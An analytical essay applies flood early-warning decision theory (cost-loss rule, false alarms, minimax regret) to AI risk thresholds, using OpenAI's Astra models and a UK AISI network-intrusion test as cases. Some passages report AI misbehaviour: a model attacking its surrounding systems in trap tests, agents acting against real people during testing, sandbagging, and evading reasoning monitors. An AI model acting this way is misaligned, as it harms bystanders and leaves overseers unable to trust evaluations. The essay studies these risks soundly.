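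OpenAI released Astra after separately judging that its safeguards were now sufficient. The company limited the most advanced cyber features to approved users, added monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task, and trained Astra to refuse more requests. On a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters sit behind this layer. The framework doesn't give a figure for what counts as sufficient, so an outsider can't tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate plus the filters meets the standard. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security.

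OpenAI also had an escape clause, much like the one Karnofsky suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts on Astra.

### A test by the UK government

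Three months after the rating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, published an outside check. It had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the network's design.

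AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

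The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results relate to the second criterion, which covers a new attack on a hardened target when the model is given only a broad goal. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. The network was smaller than most company networks, and it had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. "Hardened target" is therefore a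 fair description of Zero Energy's design, but a less accurate one of the network the models actually faced.

The twelve successful runs also can't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on a hundred different networks, because they all took place on one network with one setup error. They are like twelve forecasts of the same flood. The model is clearly reliable on this network, since twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate were below about 78%.

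The test's timing limits how much it could contribute to OpenAI's decisions. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, so the findings could in principle have influenced the release. People outside the institute and OpenAI saw the results two weeks after the launch.

### Almost no past events to check against

Hassan could check the Jamuna triggers against records going back to 1987, but those records contained only five floods at the activation level. By December 2026, OpenAI had rated three closely related models as Critical.

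A developer would need to see its tests catch 29 dangerous models in a row to be 95% confident that they catch at least nine out of ten. A test that catches exactly 90% would do this just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The developer would also need some independent way of knowing that all 29 models were dangerous. No developer will have a record like that soon, and by the time one did, the tests would be out of date.

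The gap comes partly from how thresholds are defined. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm would be new, and it defines a Critical ability as one that opens a route to harm with "no ready precedent". A threshold defined this way can't have a record of past cases. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

AI triggers depend on two links, and both lack data. On the Jamuna, the first link ran from the forecast to the water level, and the second from the water level to the damage. The house survey in Bogra established the second. In AI, the first link runs from the test to the model's real ability, and testers can at least investigate it. The second runs from that ability to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. For the second link, OpenAI relies on a threat model, a reasoned account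 of how an attacker might use the ability. Its own Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model.

### What can stand in for a record

Uplift studies come closest to a controlled experiment. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, then set both the same task. The uplift is the difference between their success rates. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to this kind of comparison, since a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide.

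Dangerous tasks are hard, so few people succeed in either group, which makes the evidence weak. If 10 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 5 of 100 without it, the estimated uplift is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +12. The model may have doubled the novices' chances or had no effect. Uplift studies are also poorly suited to the Critical cyber threshold, which concerns a model acting alone. A simulated network such as Zero Energy tests that more directly.

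Incidents offer some real events to learn from. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did something close to a flood planner's back-test. It checked whether the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, and it believes they would have. It also built traps from the hardest tasks in the original test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

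This is useful, but it is one incident, and the company that had it also designed the back-test. The incident also shows that a trigger based only on capability will miss harm that comes from a model's behaviour. Agents broke into a real company's systems before OpenAI had rated any model as Critical. The less capable model was the one that attacked its surroundings, so a threshold based only on capability would have ranked the two models the wrong way round for this risk. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so it doesn't count as a missed event.

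Expert forecasts could in theory replace a base rate, but in 2026 they were too low. According to Thesis9, the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber ability during the year. It had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it on first use. A developer that set its lead time by those forecasts would have been late, though one year of surprises in the same direction doesn't prove a lasting bias.

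Developers can also add a safety margin, such as Karnofsky's buffer, but they have to guess the size of the forecast error it should cover. The Jamuna agencies had measured theirs when they lowered their trigger by 15 cm to allow for it. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August worked as a margin because the company tightened controls once it could no longer rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. It had taken a similar approach to the High level in December 2025, when it began planning as though any new model might reach it (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*).

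A margin only helps if abilities rise gradually enough for someone to notice the approach, as rivers usually do. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, and its successor Astra, released in September, succeeded every time, with no result in between to serve as a warning. A margin of one model generation would have given about two months' notice, so work on a safeguard that takes a year to build has to start well before any test shows a need for it.

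### Can the tests be trusted?

Some capability tests, like the biology questions in Karnofsky's example, are easier than causing the harm itself. They tend to overstate the danger, so developers can use them to rule it out. Other tests, like breaking into Zero Energy, require the model to do something close to the harm. A model that succeeds has the ability, so developers can use these tests to confirm danger. But they tend to understate it, because a model that fails may still be capable. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the network with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

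The first half of that strategy depends on the model doing its best. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that in some cases they adjust their answers to appear less dangerous. If a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, its failure on an easy test would provide no reassurance. Sandbagging would not undermine the Zero Energy result, because a model can't break into a network without having the ability to do so. As models get better at recognising tests, evidence that they are safe therefore becomes less reliable, while evidence that they are dangerous remains good.

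OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. These monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra's contains less incriminating material than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show that it can do this but not that it does so unprompted.

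The trend goes beyond one company. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

To address sandbagging, OpenAI's framework requires testers either to find a way to draw out the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit for it. That limit is another safety margin, and setting it requires an estimate of how far the model's ability might exceed its test results. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings for this reason. Without that access, governments may soon struggle to verify what developers tell them about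 the risk of losing control of a model.

Outside testers now depend on the developer for that access, and the developer runs most of the tests itself. Still, OpenAI rated its own model at the highest level, which counts against the suspicion that a company will always find a reason for its trigger not to fire. The rating alone did not block the release. OpenAI could release the model because it judged the safeguards good enough, and the framework leaves that decision to its leadership too.

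Unlike reading a river gauge, testing an AI system for dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. OpenAI rated and released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, during this pause. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most of its testing that week.

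## How should a false alarm be weighed against a missed event?

The Ugandan disaster managers judged by instinct that acting in vain about half the time was acceptable. Forecasters also have a formal method, the cost-loss rule, which dates from the early twentieth century. It compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would prevent, and gives the lowest probability of the event at which acting is worthwhile.

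### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an agency could hand out cash before a possible flood. Acting costs *C*, whether or not the flood comes. The flood would cause a loss *L*, and acting would prevent a share *e* of it. The probability of the flood is *p*.

If the agency does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it acts, it pays *C* and still expects to lose the part that it can't prevent, *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is cheaper on average when

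*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The threshold is therefore the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. With *C* = 1, *L* = 10 and *e* = 0.4, acting prevents a loss of 4, so the threshold is 25%. At a probability of 30% the agency should act, even though the flood probably won't come.

In this example, a false alarm wastes 1. A missed flood costs a net 3, because the agency fails to prevent a loss of 4 but keeps the 1 it would have spent on acting. A missed flood is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the agency should accept up to three false alarms for each hit.

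The threshold calculation includes *e* so that it divides by the preventable loss. Without *e*, it would divide by the whole loss and give a threshold of 10% here, which would be right only if cash could prevent all the losses from a flood. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* shows that the rest of the theory still works when the preventable loss replaces the whole loss.

Richardson also collects cost-loss ratios from real businesses, and most are low: 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Because the ratios differ, the same forecast can be useful to some people and worthless to others. In one winter of five-day rain forecasts, a yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. A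 weather service can't choose the right threshold for its users without knowing their costs, but it can publish probabilities and let them choose.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a chosen limit how much harm people expect the actions to prevent. If the Ugandan managers meant their limit of five in ten literally, they believed the actions would prevent harm worth at least twice their cost.

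### What a whole system is worth

The rule covers a single decision with a known probability. To judge a trigger that will run for years, planners need its average value per period, compared with never acting:

*sH* · *eL* − [*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*] · *C* − *K*.

Here *s* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *K* the standing cost of keeping the system ready. The first term is the loss that the agency prevents when the trigger fires and a flood follows. The term in square brackets is the share of periods in which the trigger fires, whether or not a flood follows, and each firing costs *C*. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives an equivalent formula for the case where action prevents the whole loss and there is no standing cost.

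Take a flood that comes one year in five (*s* = 0.2) and a trigger with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The costs are the same as before.

| Strategy | Share of years in which the agency acts | Average gain per year, before *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 0 |
| Act every year | 100% | −0.2 |
| Follow the trigger | 22% | 0.34 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 20% | 0.6 |

Acting every year loses money because the chance of a flood in an average year is 20%, below the 25% threshold. The trigger achieves more than half the gain of a perfect forecast, even though it misses three floods in ten and 36% of its alarms are false.

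The formula for the system and the rule for a single decision are the same test. Ignoring standing costs, a trigger is worth having if the share of its alarms that are correct exceeds *C* / (*eL*). Here 64% are correct, well above the required 25%.

### Why rare events are so much harder

Now suppose that the flood comes once in a hundred years and nothing else changes.

| | Flood one year in 5 | Flood one year in 100 |
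|---|---|---|
| Years with a correct alarm | 14% | 0.7% |
| Years with a false alarm | 8% | 9.9% |
| False alarm ratio | 36% | 93% |
| Average gain per year, before *K* | 0.34 | −0.08 |
| Preventable loss needed to break even, before *K* | 1.6 × *C* | 15 × *C* |

The trigger is as accurate as before, but it now does more harm than good. It is seven times as likely to fire in a flood year as in a dry one (70% against 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of a flood by seven. Odds of 1 to 4 become 7 to 4, a probability of 64%, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 7 to 99, a probability of less than 7%. To reach the 25% threshold, an alarm would have to multiply those initial odds of 1 to 99 by 33. With the same hit rate, that would mean cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to about 2%.

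Few relief actions are likely to prevent losses worth fifteen times their cost. *Saving lives, time and money* (2025) reports benefits of up to $7 for every $1 spent on anticipatory action in countries such as Kenya and Nepal. Even if every correct alarm achieved that 7-to-1 return, it would be less than half of what the one-in-a-hundred-year trigger needs. The system also has standing costs. Even a perfect forecast of this flood would gain, on average, only 3% of the cost of one response each year, so readiness costs above that would outweigh the benefit.

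Stephenson shows that the problem grows as events become more extreme, because forecasts usually catch a smaller share of them. The trigger beats never acting only if it fires less than *H* × *eL*/*C* times as often as the event happens. That limit is 2.8 in the example, but if the hit rate fell to 10% it would be only 0.4, so the agency would have to issue fewer warnings than there are floods.

The 2018 floods in Kerala, India, are an example of a hit rate close to zero. In *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030*, Palmer (2020) recalls a speaker who was proud that the European forecasting centre had forecast, a week ahead, a 30% chance of very heavy rain, two standard deviations above normal. An Indian scientist in the audience replied that nobody in Kerala would notice such rain, and that the real event had been closer to fifteen standard deviations. Palmer puts the probability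 of that event in a week-ahead forecast at essentially zero, so no reasonable trigger would have fired.

Accepting frequent false alarms can be worthwhile when a missed event does much more harm than an unnecessary precaution. The Australian weather research body CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, a rare event that forecasters may be right to overpredict deliberately.

### Adapting the rule to aid

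The basic rule assumes that a false alarm costs the same as a correct one. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add an extra cost, Δ*C*, which arises only when the agency acts in vain. Staff may have to take supplies back to the warehouse, for instance, or the agency's reputation may suffer. With partial protection included, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + Δ*C*) / (*eL* + Δ*C*).

A false alarm can also harm the people who heed it. Farmers in southern Africa planted less land because they expected El Niño to bring a drought in 1998, but the drought didn't come.

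Other actions do some good even without a disaster. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues mention hygiene education, and the same is true of cash for a family that was already poor. If this leftover benefit is worth *B*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *B*) / (*eL* − *B*). These adjustments can matter as much as the quality of the forecast:

| Action costing 1 that prevents a loss of 4 | Threshold |
|---|---|
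| A false alarm wastes the whole cost | 25% |
| A false alarm wastes the cost and does further harm worth 1 | 40% |
| Half the spending is still useful after a false alarm | 14% |

If a false alarm wasted nothing, the threshold would be zero. The agency would then have no reason to wait for a forecast and could hand out the cash as ordinary aid.

Emergency responders in the UK seem to have had a high Δ*C* in mind. They indicated that they could feasibly do no more than raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alerts were correct. For an action that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 4, a 70% threshold makes sense only if each false alarm does further harm worth 6. The responders may have feared that much harm, or they may never have weighed false alarms against missed events.

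A limited fund also raises the threshold, because money spent on a false alarm may not be there for the next flood. Suppose a fund can pay for only one response in two years. Keeping the money for the second year has an expected value of 0.34, the figure for the one-in-five-year trigger above. In the first year, the agency should therefore act only if the expected gain, 4*p* − 1, is more than 0.34, which raises the threshold from 25% to 33.5%. In the second year it returns to 25%. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues similarly suggest spending cautiously at the start of a budget period and more freely towards the end. If a fund has to cover several forecast levels, they would divide the money in proportion to the chance of disaster at each level and drop any level whose share is too small to pay for an action.

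Some harms have no agreed monetary value, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues accept that the inequality can't capture everything. They ask the people who carry out the plan to judge whether the result is acceptable. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* (Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, 2018) sets three conditions for using the method in aid: planners must count the harm of acting in vain, choose openly between getting the most value for money and preventing an acceptable amount of loss, and check that the threshold holds for all the costs and losses the action might have.

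The choice in the second condition can change which trigger an agency picks. A looser version of the one-in-five-year trigger might catch 95% of floods but also fire in 35% of dry years. Its average gain would be 0.29, slightly less than the stricter trigger's 0.34. An agency that wants the highest average gain should keep the stricter trigger, but one that has promised to reach people before nine in ten floods should choose the looser one. That agency would have to accept that 60% of its alarms will be false, but it would still do better than if it never acted.

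The third condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the decision doesn't always depend on the exact value of *e*. If cash could prevent anywhere from 20% to 60% of the loss, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% down to 17%. The strict trigger passes at both ends of this range because 64% of its alarms are correct. The same trigger for a one-in-a-hundred-year flood fails at both ends.

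The costs aren't constant either. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on how losses build up when one extreme follows another. Model error would also distort all of these calculations. Palmer warns that if forecast probabilities are unreliable, agencies will either miss the worst disasters or waste their funds until donors withdraw.

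### One AI model, two responses

AI developers rarely state a probability (*p*) or a loss (*L*). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that risk combines likelihood and severity, but complete risk models are extremely difficult to build, so developers commonly use a model's capability as a proxy. The cost-loss rule can at least show what this proxy leaves out. The figures in the following example are invented.

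Suppose a new model could help someone cause $100 billion of damage within a year. Its developer can add safeguards, such as monitoring and identity checks for some users, or halt training for six months.

| | Extra safeguards | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (*C*) | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Share of the loss prevented (*e*) | 30% | 60% |
| Loss prevented (*eL*) | $30 billion | $60 billion |
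| Threshold, *C* / (*eL*) | 0.17% | 33% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 200, so the two responses can't share one. If the developer used 10% for both, it would do nothing at a risk of 1%, even though the safeguards would be worth six times their cost. At a risk of 15%, it would halt training at a cost of $20 billion to prevent an expected loss of $9 billion.

These thresholds apply to the probability of the damage, but a capability test measures only whether the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose the tests suggest a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and a model with the ability has a 2% chance of leading to the damage within the year. The probability of damage is then 1%, which is enough to justify the safeguards but far too low to justify the halt. Even if the tests proved that the model had the ability, the probability would rise only to 2%, so on these figures a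 capability test alone could never justify the halt.

The order of the responses matters too. Once in place, the safeguards prevent 30% of the loss. Halting training and keeping the model out of use would make them redundant, so the halt would prevent only another 30% and its threshold would double to 67%. A developer that judges each response separately will therefore overestimate how much the more drastic one adds.

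The structure of OpenAI's framework is roughly right, since it reserves the halt for the higher of its two levels. The company tightened its controls on Astra under a "cannot rule out" standard. That standard is sensible for a precaution that imposes a fairly small burden, but it would be a poor one for a burdensome precaution unless the possible loss were enormous.

The value of *e* for a halt is in dispute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause by AI developers. In its model, the probability of a global catastrophe is 6.7% if everyone pauses for 24 months. If only the leading developer pauses, it has 12 months before a rival overtakes it, and the probability is 29%. When the model assumes that AI advances half as fast, the two figures rise to 26% and 49%. How much a halt prevents therefore depends on what other companies do, which a company can't control through its own policy.

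### When nobody knows the base rate

These calculations need a probability, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. Testing may not provide it either. Kaur (2026), who works for a security company, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how much a clean test result should change a developer's estimate of risk. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If the model then gives no harmful answers in a test of 520 prompts, the probability of the higher rate should fall only from 50% to about 44%. For much rarer harms, even 100,000 prompts would change the estimate little. Kaur adds that the base rates of the gravest harms are contested and largely unmeasured.

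A planner can sometimes decide without knowing the exact base rate by calculating the value at which the decision would change. The flood trigger with a 70% hit rate breaks even, before standing costs, if the flood happens about once every 22 years. An agency that is confident of at least one flood a decade doesn't need a more precise estimate. In the invented example, a developer that can't say whether the risk is 1% or 10% should add the safeguards but not halt, because both figures are far above the 0.17% threshold for safeguards and well below the 33% threshold for a halt.

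This method fails when the break-even point falls inside the range of disagreement. If the damage were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the halt would break even at a risk of 3.3%. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 10% would then disagree about the halt, and the calculation could not show who was right.

One response is to choose an option that does acceptably well across the whole range of estimates, even if it isn't the best for any one of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) calls this robust satisficing and discusses challenges to it as a general decision rule. People can still disagree about which estimates belong in the range and what result counts as acceptable.

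### Losses with no upper limit

The rule fails if the loss is infinite. *C* / (*eL*) is then zero for any action with even a slight effect, so the rule justifies every precaution, however small the probability, and can't rank them. It also can't assess a precaution that might backfire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If a halt might either prevent an infinite loss or cause one, the expected loss is infinite whether or not the developer halts.

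Economists faced a similar problem in climate policy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that nobody knows enough to put a tight limit on the possible damage, so very large losses remain likely enough to dominate the calculation even if society gives less weight to losses in the distant future. The economist William Nordhaus objected that this result depends on treating a complete loss of consumption as infinitely bad. In a passage reproduced by the advocacy blog MasterResource, he points out that this unrealistically implies a society would pay any amount to avoid an infinitesimal chance of such a loss.

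The simplest reply is to put a finite figure on the loss. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that US policymakers value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even without counting future generations. The working-paper version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. By the cost-loss rule, that was worthwhile if it prevented at least roughly a tenth of the expected deaths.

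A finite figure keeps the rule usable but doesn't settle the argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that even with a catastrophe probability near 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk. If the invented example used Jones's price of $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, and the threshold for the $20 billion halt would fall from 33% to about 0.001%. But the $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks, and it is doubtful whether it still means anything when everyone might die.

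The cost of the halt is just as open to dispute. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The argument is that existing people will die anyway without the medical advances it might bring, so delay leads to deaths. In the extreme case where superintelligence would end all deaths, about 30 million people would die if a halt postponed it by six months. If the halt prevented 60% of a risk to all 8 billion people, its threshold would be 30 million / 4.8 billion, or about 0.6%. The threshold for the same halt is therefore 33%, 0.001% or 0.6%, depending on what counts as a cost and what as a loss, and better capability tests would not resolve that disagreement.

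Another approach is to limit the risk directly, without putting a value on the loss. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a ceiling on the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a ceiling together with a deadline for each new capability, set so that a rival doesn't catch up.

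In Gan's scenario, without further safety research, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the developer would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity of safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power. That is about 17 months in total, and the deadline allows 30. The developer can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured that productivity. One policy that would keep both promises lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the lost value separately and does not convert one into the other. The figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off but are not a forecast.

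A ceiling still depends on an unstated value judgement. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, and someone has to decide that this is tolerable and that 2% a month is not. Outside assessors would also have to measure the monthly risk, and they still lack a base rate for doing so.

### When there is no long run

The cost-loss rule minimises the average loss over many decisions. An agency that acts on dozens of floods can expect its good and bad luck to even out, but a company that trains only a few very powerful models can't. If a catastrophe were large enough, nobody would survive to benefit from later decisions.

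Another argument for weighing outcomes by their probability doesn't rely on long-run averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes representation theorems. These show that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability), even in a one-off choice. Someone who rejects the conditions can reject the conclusion, and the theorems don't specify how bad each outcome is.

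That freedom lets a decision-maker give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Richardson suggests asking people to choose between paying *C* for certain and risking a loss of *L*. Someone who would rather pay once the chance of loss passes 15% has a threshold of 15%, whatever the ratio of *C* to *L*. Most people are probably risk-averse, so their thresholds should be lower than the basic rule implies.

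In Stephenson's example, there is one freezing day a month on average, and protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. Average loss is lowest with a false alarm rate of 8%, or about three warnings a month. A user who wants to limit the damage in the worst 1% of months should accept a false alarm rate of 23%, or about seven warnings. This difference grows as events become rarer, so limiting the worst losses is a better argument for tolerating false alarms about catastrophes than reducing the average loss alone.

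Caution is a less clear guide to whether to halt AI training. Because a catastrophe can't be undone and a company can end a halt after two weeks, there is reason to halt while waiting for better evidence. But a long halt might let a less careful rival take the lead, which could also be irreversible. People who don't trust any of the probabilities sometimes use a different rule, minimax regret, and choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

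## What happens to trust and regret when the disaster does not come?

People use "regret" in three senses, so whether an agency should regret acting on a false alarm depends on which sense they mean.

The first sense of regret is disappointment at a bad outcome. Suppose an agency's threshold is 25%, it hands out cash when the forecast gives a 60% chance of a flood, and no flood comes. The agency has spent the money, but its decision was sound and it should make the same one again. The second is regret over a decision that was wrong on the evidence. An agency that acts at 10% when its threshold is 25% has made a mistake, even if a flood follows. The third is a formal measure from decision theory, which compares what someone did with the best they could have done in hindsight.

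People easily mistake the first kind of regret for the second. Thompson and Gibbins observe that some people trust a scheme more if its managers reassess the trigger after a false alarm to "stop it from happening again". If the trigger was sound, changing it after one unlucky result will probably make it worse. Thompson and Gibbins prefer to run a scheme consistently for long enough to show whether false alarms occur as often as its designers intended.

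### Minimax regret

For the action that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 4, the formal regret in each case is:

| | Flood comes | No flood comes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency acts | 0 | 1 |
| Agency does nothing | 3 | 0 |

In the cost-loss example, a false alarm costs 1 and a missed flood costs 3, so the worst case is 1 if the agency acts and 3 if it does nothing. Minimax regret picks the option with the smaller worst case, so the agency should act.

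The calculation doesn't include a probability, which makes it attractive when nobody knows the base rate. But minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of a flood, whatever the real chance. If the agency instead weights each regret by its probability, acting is better when (1 − *p*) × 1 is less than *p* × 3, or when *p* is above 25%, which is the same threshold as in the cost-loss rule. For a flood that comes once in a hundred years, an agency using minimax regret would act every year and spend 100 per century to prevent a loss of 4.

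A large enough assumed loss therefore justifies any action. In the invented AI example, a $20 billion halt would prevent $60 billion of damage, and $50 million of safeguards would prevent $30 billion. If the developer can only halt or do nothing, the largest regret is $20 billion for halting and $40 billion for doing nothing, so it should halt. If it can also choose the safeguards, their largest regret is about $10 billion, so it should choose them instead. But if someone raises the assumed damage from $100 billion to $134 billion, the developer should halt again, even though there is no new evidence about how likely the damage is. An opponent of the halt could reverse the result just as easily by adding a scenario in which a reckless rival takes the lead.

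### How agencies limit regret

Agencies can start with low-regret actions, which either cost little or stay useful if the hazard doesn't arrive. Staff checks at the first stage of a trigger are one example. Some expensive actions also qualify. In Lieberman (2021), *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money. But it comes with uncertainty*, a UN official compares two ways of getting water to 3,000 people in Somalia. Trucking in emergency water for three months costs about $94,000, while a new borehole costs $75,000 and still supplies water if the drought never comes.

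A stop rule limits regret after the trigger has fired. Suppose the action that costs 1 has two steps, 0.2 for preparation and 0.8 for delivery, and people benefit only from the delivery. Committing to the whole action makes sense above a probability of 25%. Once the agency has spent the first 0.2, only the remaining 0.8 matters, so it should continue unless the probability falls below 0.8 / 4, or 20%. When 0.2 is left to spend, it should stop only below 5%. The stopping threshold should therefore be lower than the starting one, and the gap keeps small changes in the forecast from repeatedly cancelling and restarting the work. An agency that knows it can stop can also justify starting preparation earlier.

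A stop rule is more useful for a hazard that builds slowly than for a cyclone, which may give the agency only three days to do everything. Thompson and Gibbins would add stop rules only to experienced schemes.

Agencies also try to settle in advance who accepts the risk of acting in vain. The German Red Cross's *Together We Stand* argues that disaster managers who follow a standard procedure will not be blamed if the disaster fails to arrive. That protection depends on donors agreeing to it. When the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund set aside up to $140 million for anticipatory action in 2020, its staff had to work hard to persuade donors to accept the uncertainty, according to Paris Kazis of the World Food Programme. Kazis also said that it is up to the agency carrying out the work to define the level of risk. Donors may therefore have accepted in principle that some alarms will be false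 without agreeing on how many they would tolerate.

The German Red Cross's *Closing the gap* argues that gains over time justify tolerating false alarms. Agencies can therefore prove the case only by reporting results over many activations. A trigger expected to be wrong half the time still has about a 17% chance of being wrong in at least seven of ten activations, so a donor can't learn much from one country's record.

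Pooling results from many activations helps show whether triggers are faulty. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), agencies activated 146 plans in 2025. If each had an independent 50% chance of being a false alarm, about 73 would be false alarms, and the total would rarely fall outside 61–85 by chance. A total well above 85 would suggest faulty triggers. For this check, agencies would have to publish each trigger's expected false alarm ratio beforehand and record afterwards whether the hazard came.

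In *Evaluation of Crisis Anticipation*, Turnbull, Moriniere and Tozier de la Poterie (2020) reviewed 22 activations by the Start Fund and concluded that reporting was insufficient to monitor effectiveness. They also found unanimous agreement that communities would have been worse off without the projects, but this is not very reassuring, since many of the people they consulted had raised the alerts or run the projects.

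### A weaker storm than expected

In December 2020 the Mozambique Red Cross activated its cyclone plan for the first time, before Tropical Storm Chalane. The trigger was a forecast, three days before landfall, of sustained winds of 120 km/h. Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm 'Chalane'*, by two Red Cross staff members, reports that the forecast was 117 km/h. The national weather service warned that the storm could intensify quickly, which the models were not showing. The area was also still recovering from a devastating cyclone in 2019, so the Red Cross and its partners decided to act anyway.

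Trucks carried supplies 450 km to Buzi district, where 50 volunteers handed out shelter and water kits to 1,500 households and showed people how to strengthen their homes. Chalane made landfall on 30 December and did less harm than forecast. It still damaged houses and drove families to safer places, so this was only a partial false alarm.

A few weeks later Cyclone Eloise headed for the same districts. Volunteers warned the 1,500 households, which reinforced their homes again and treated their water with the purification tablets. Partly for this reason, the two staff members conclude that the earlier activation was worth it.

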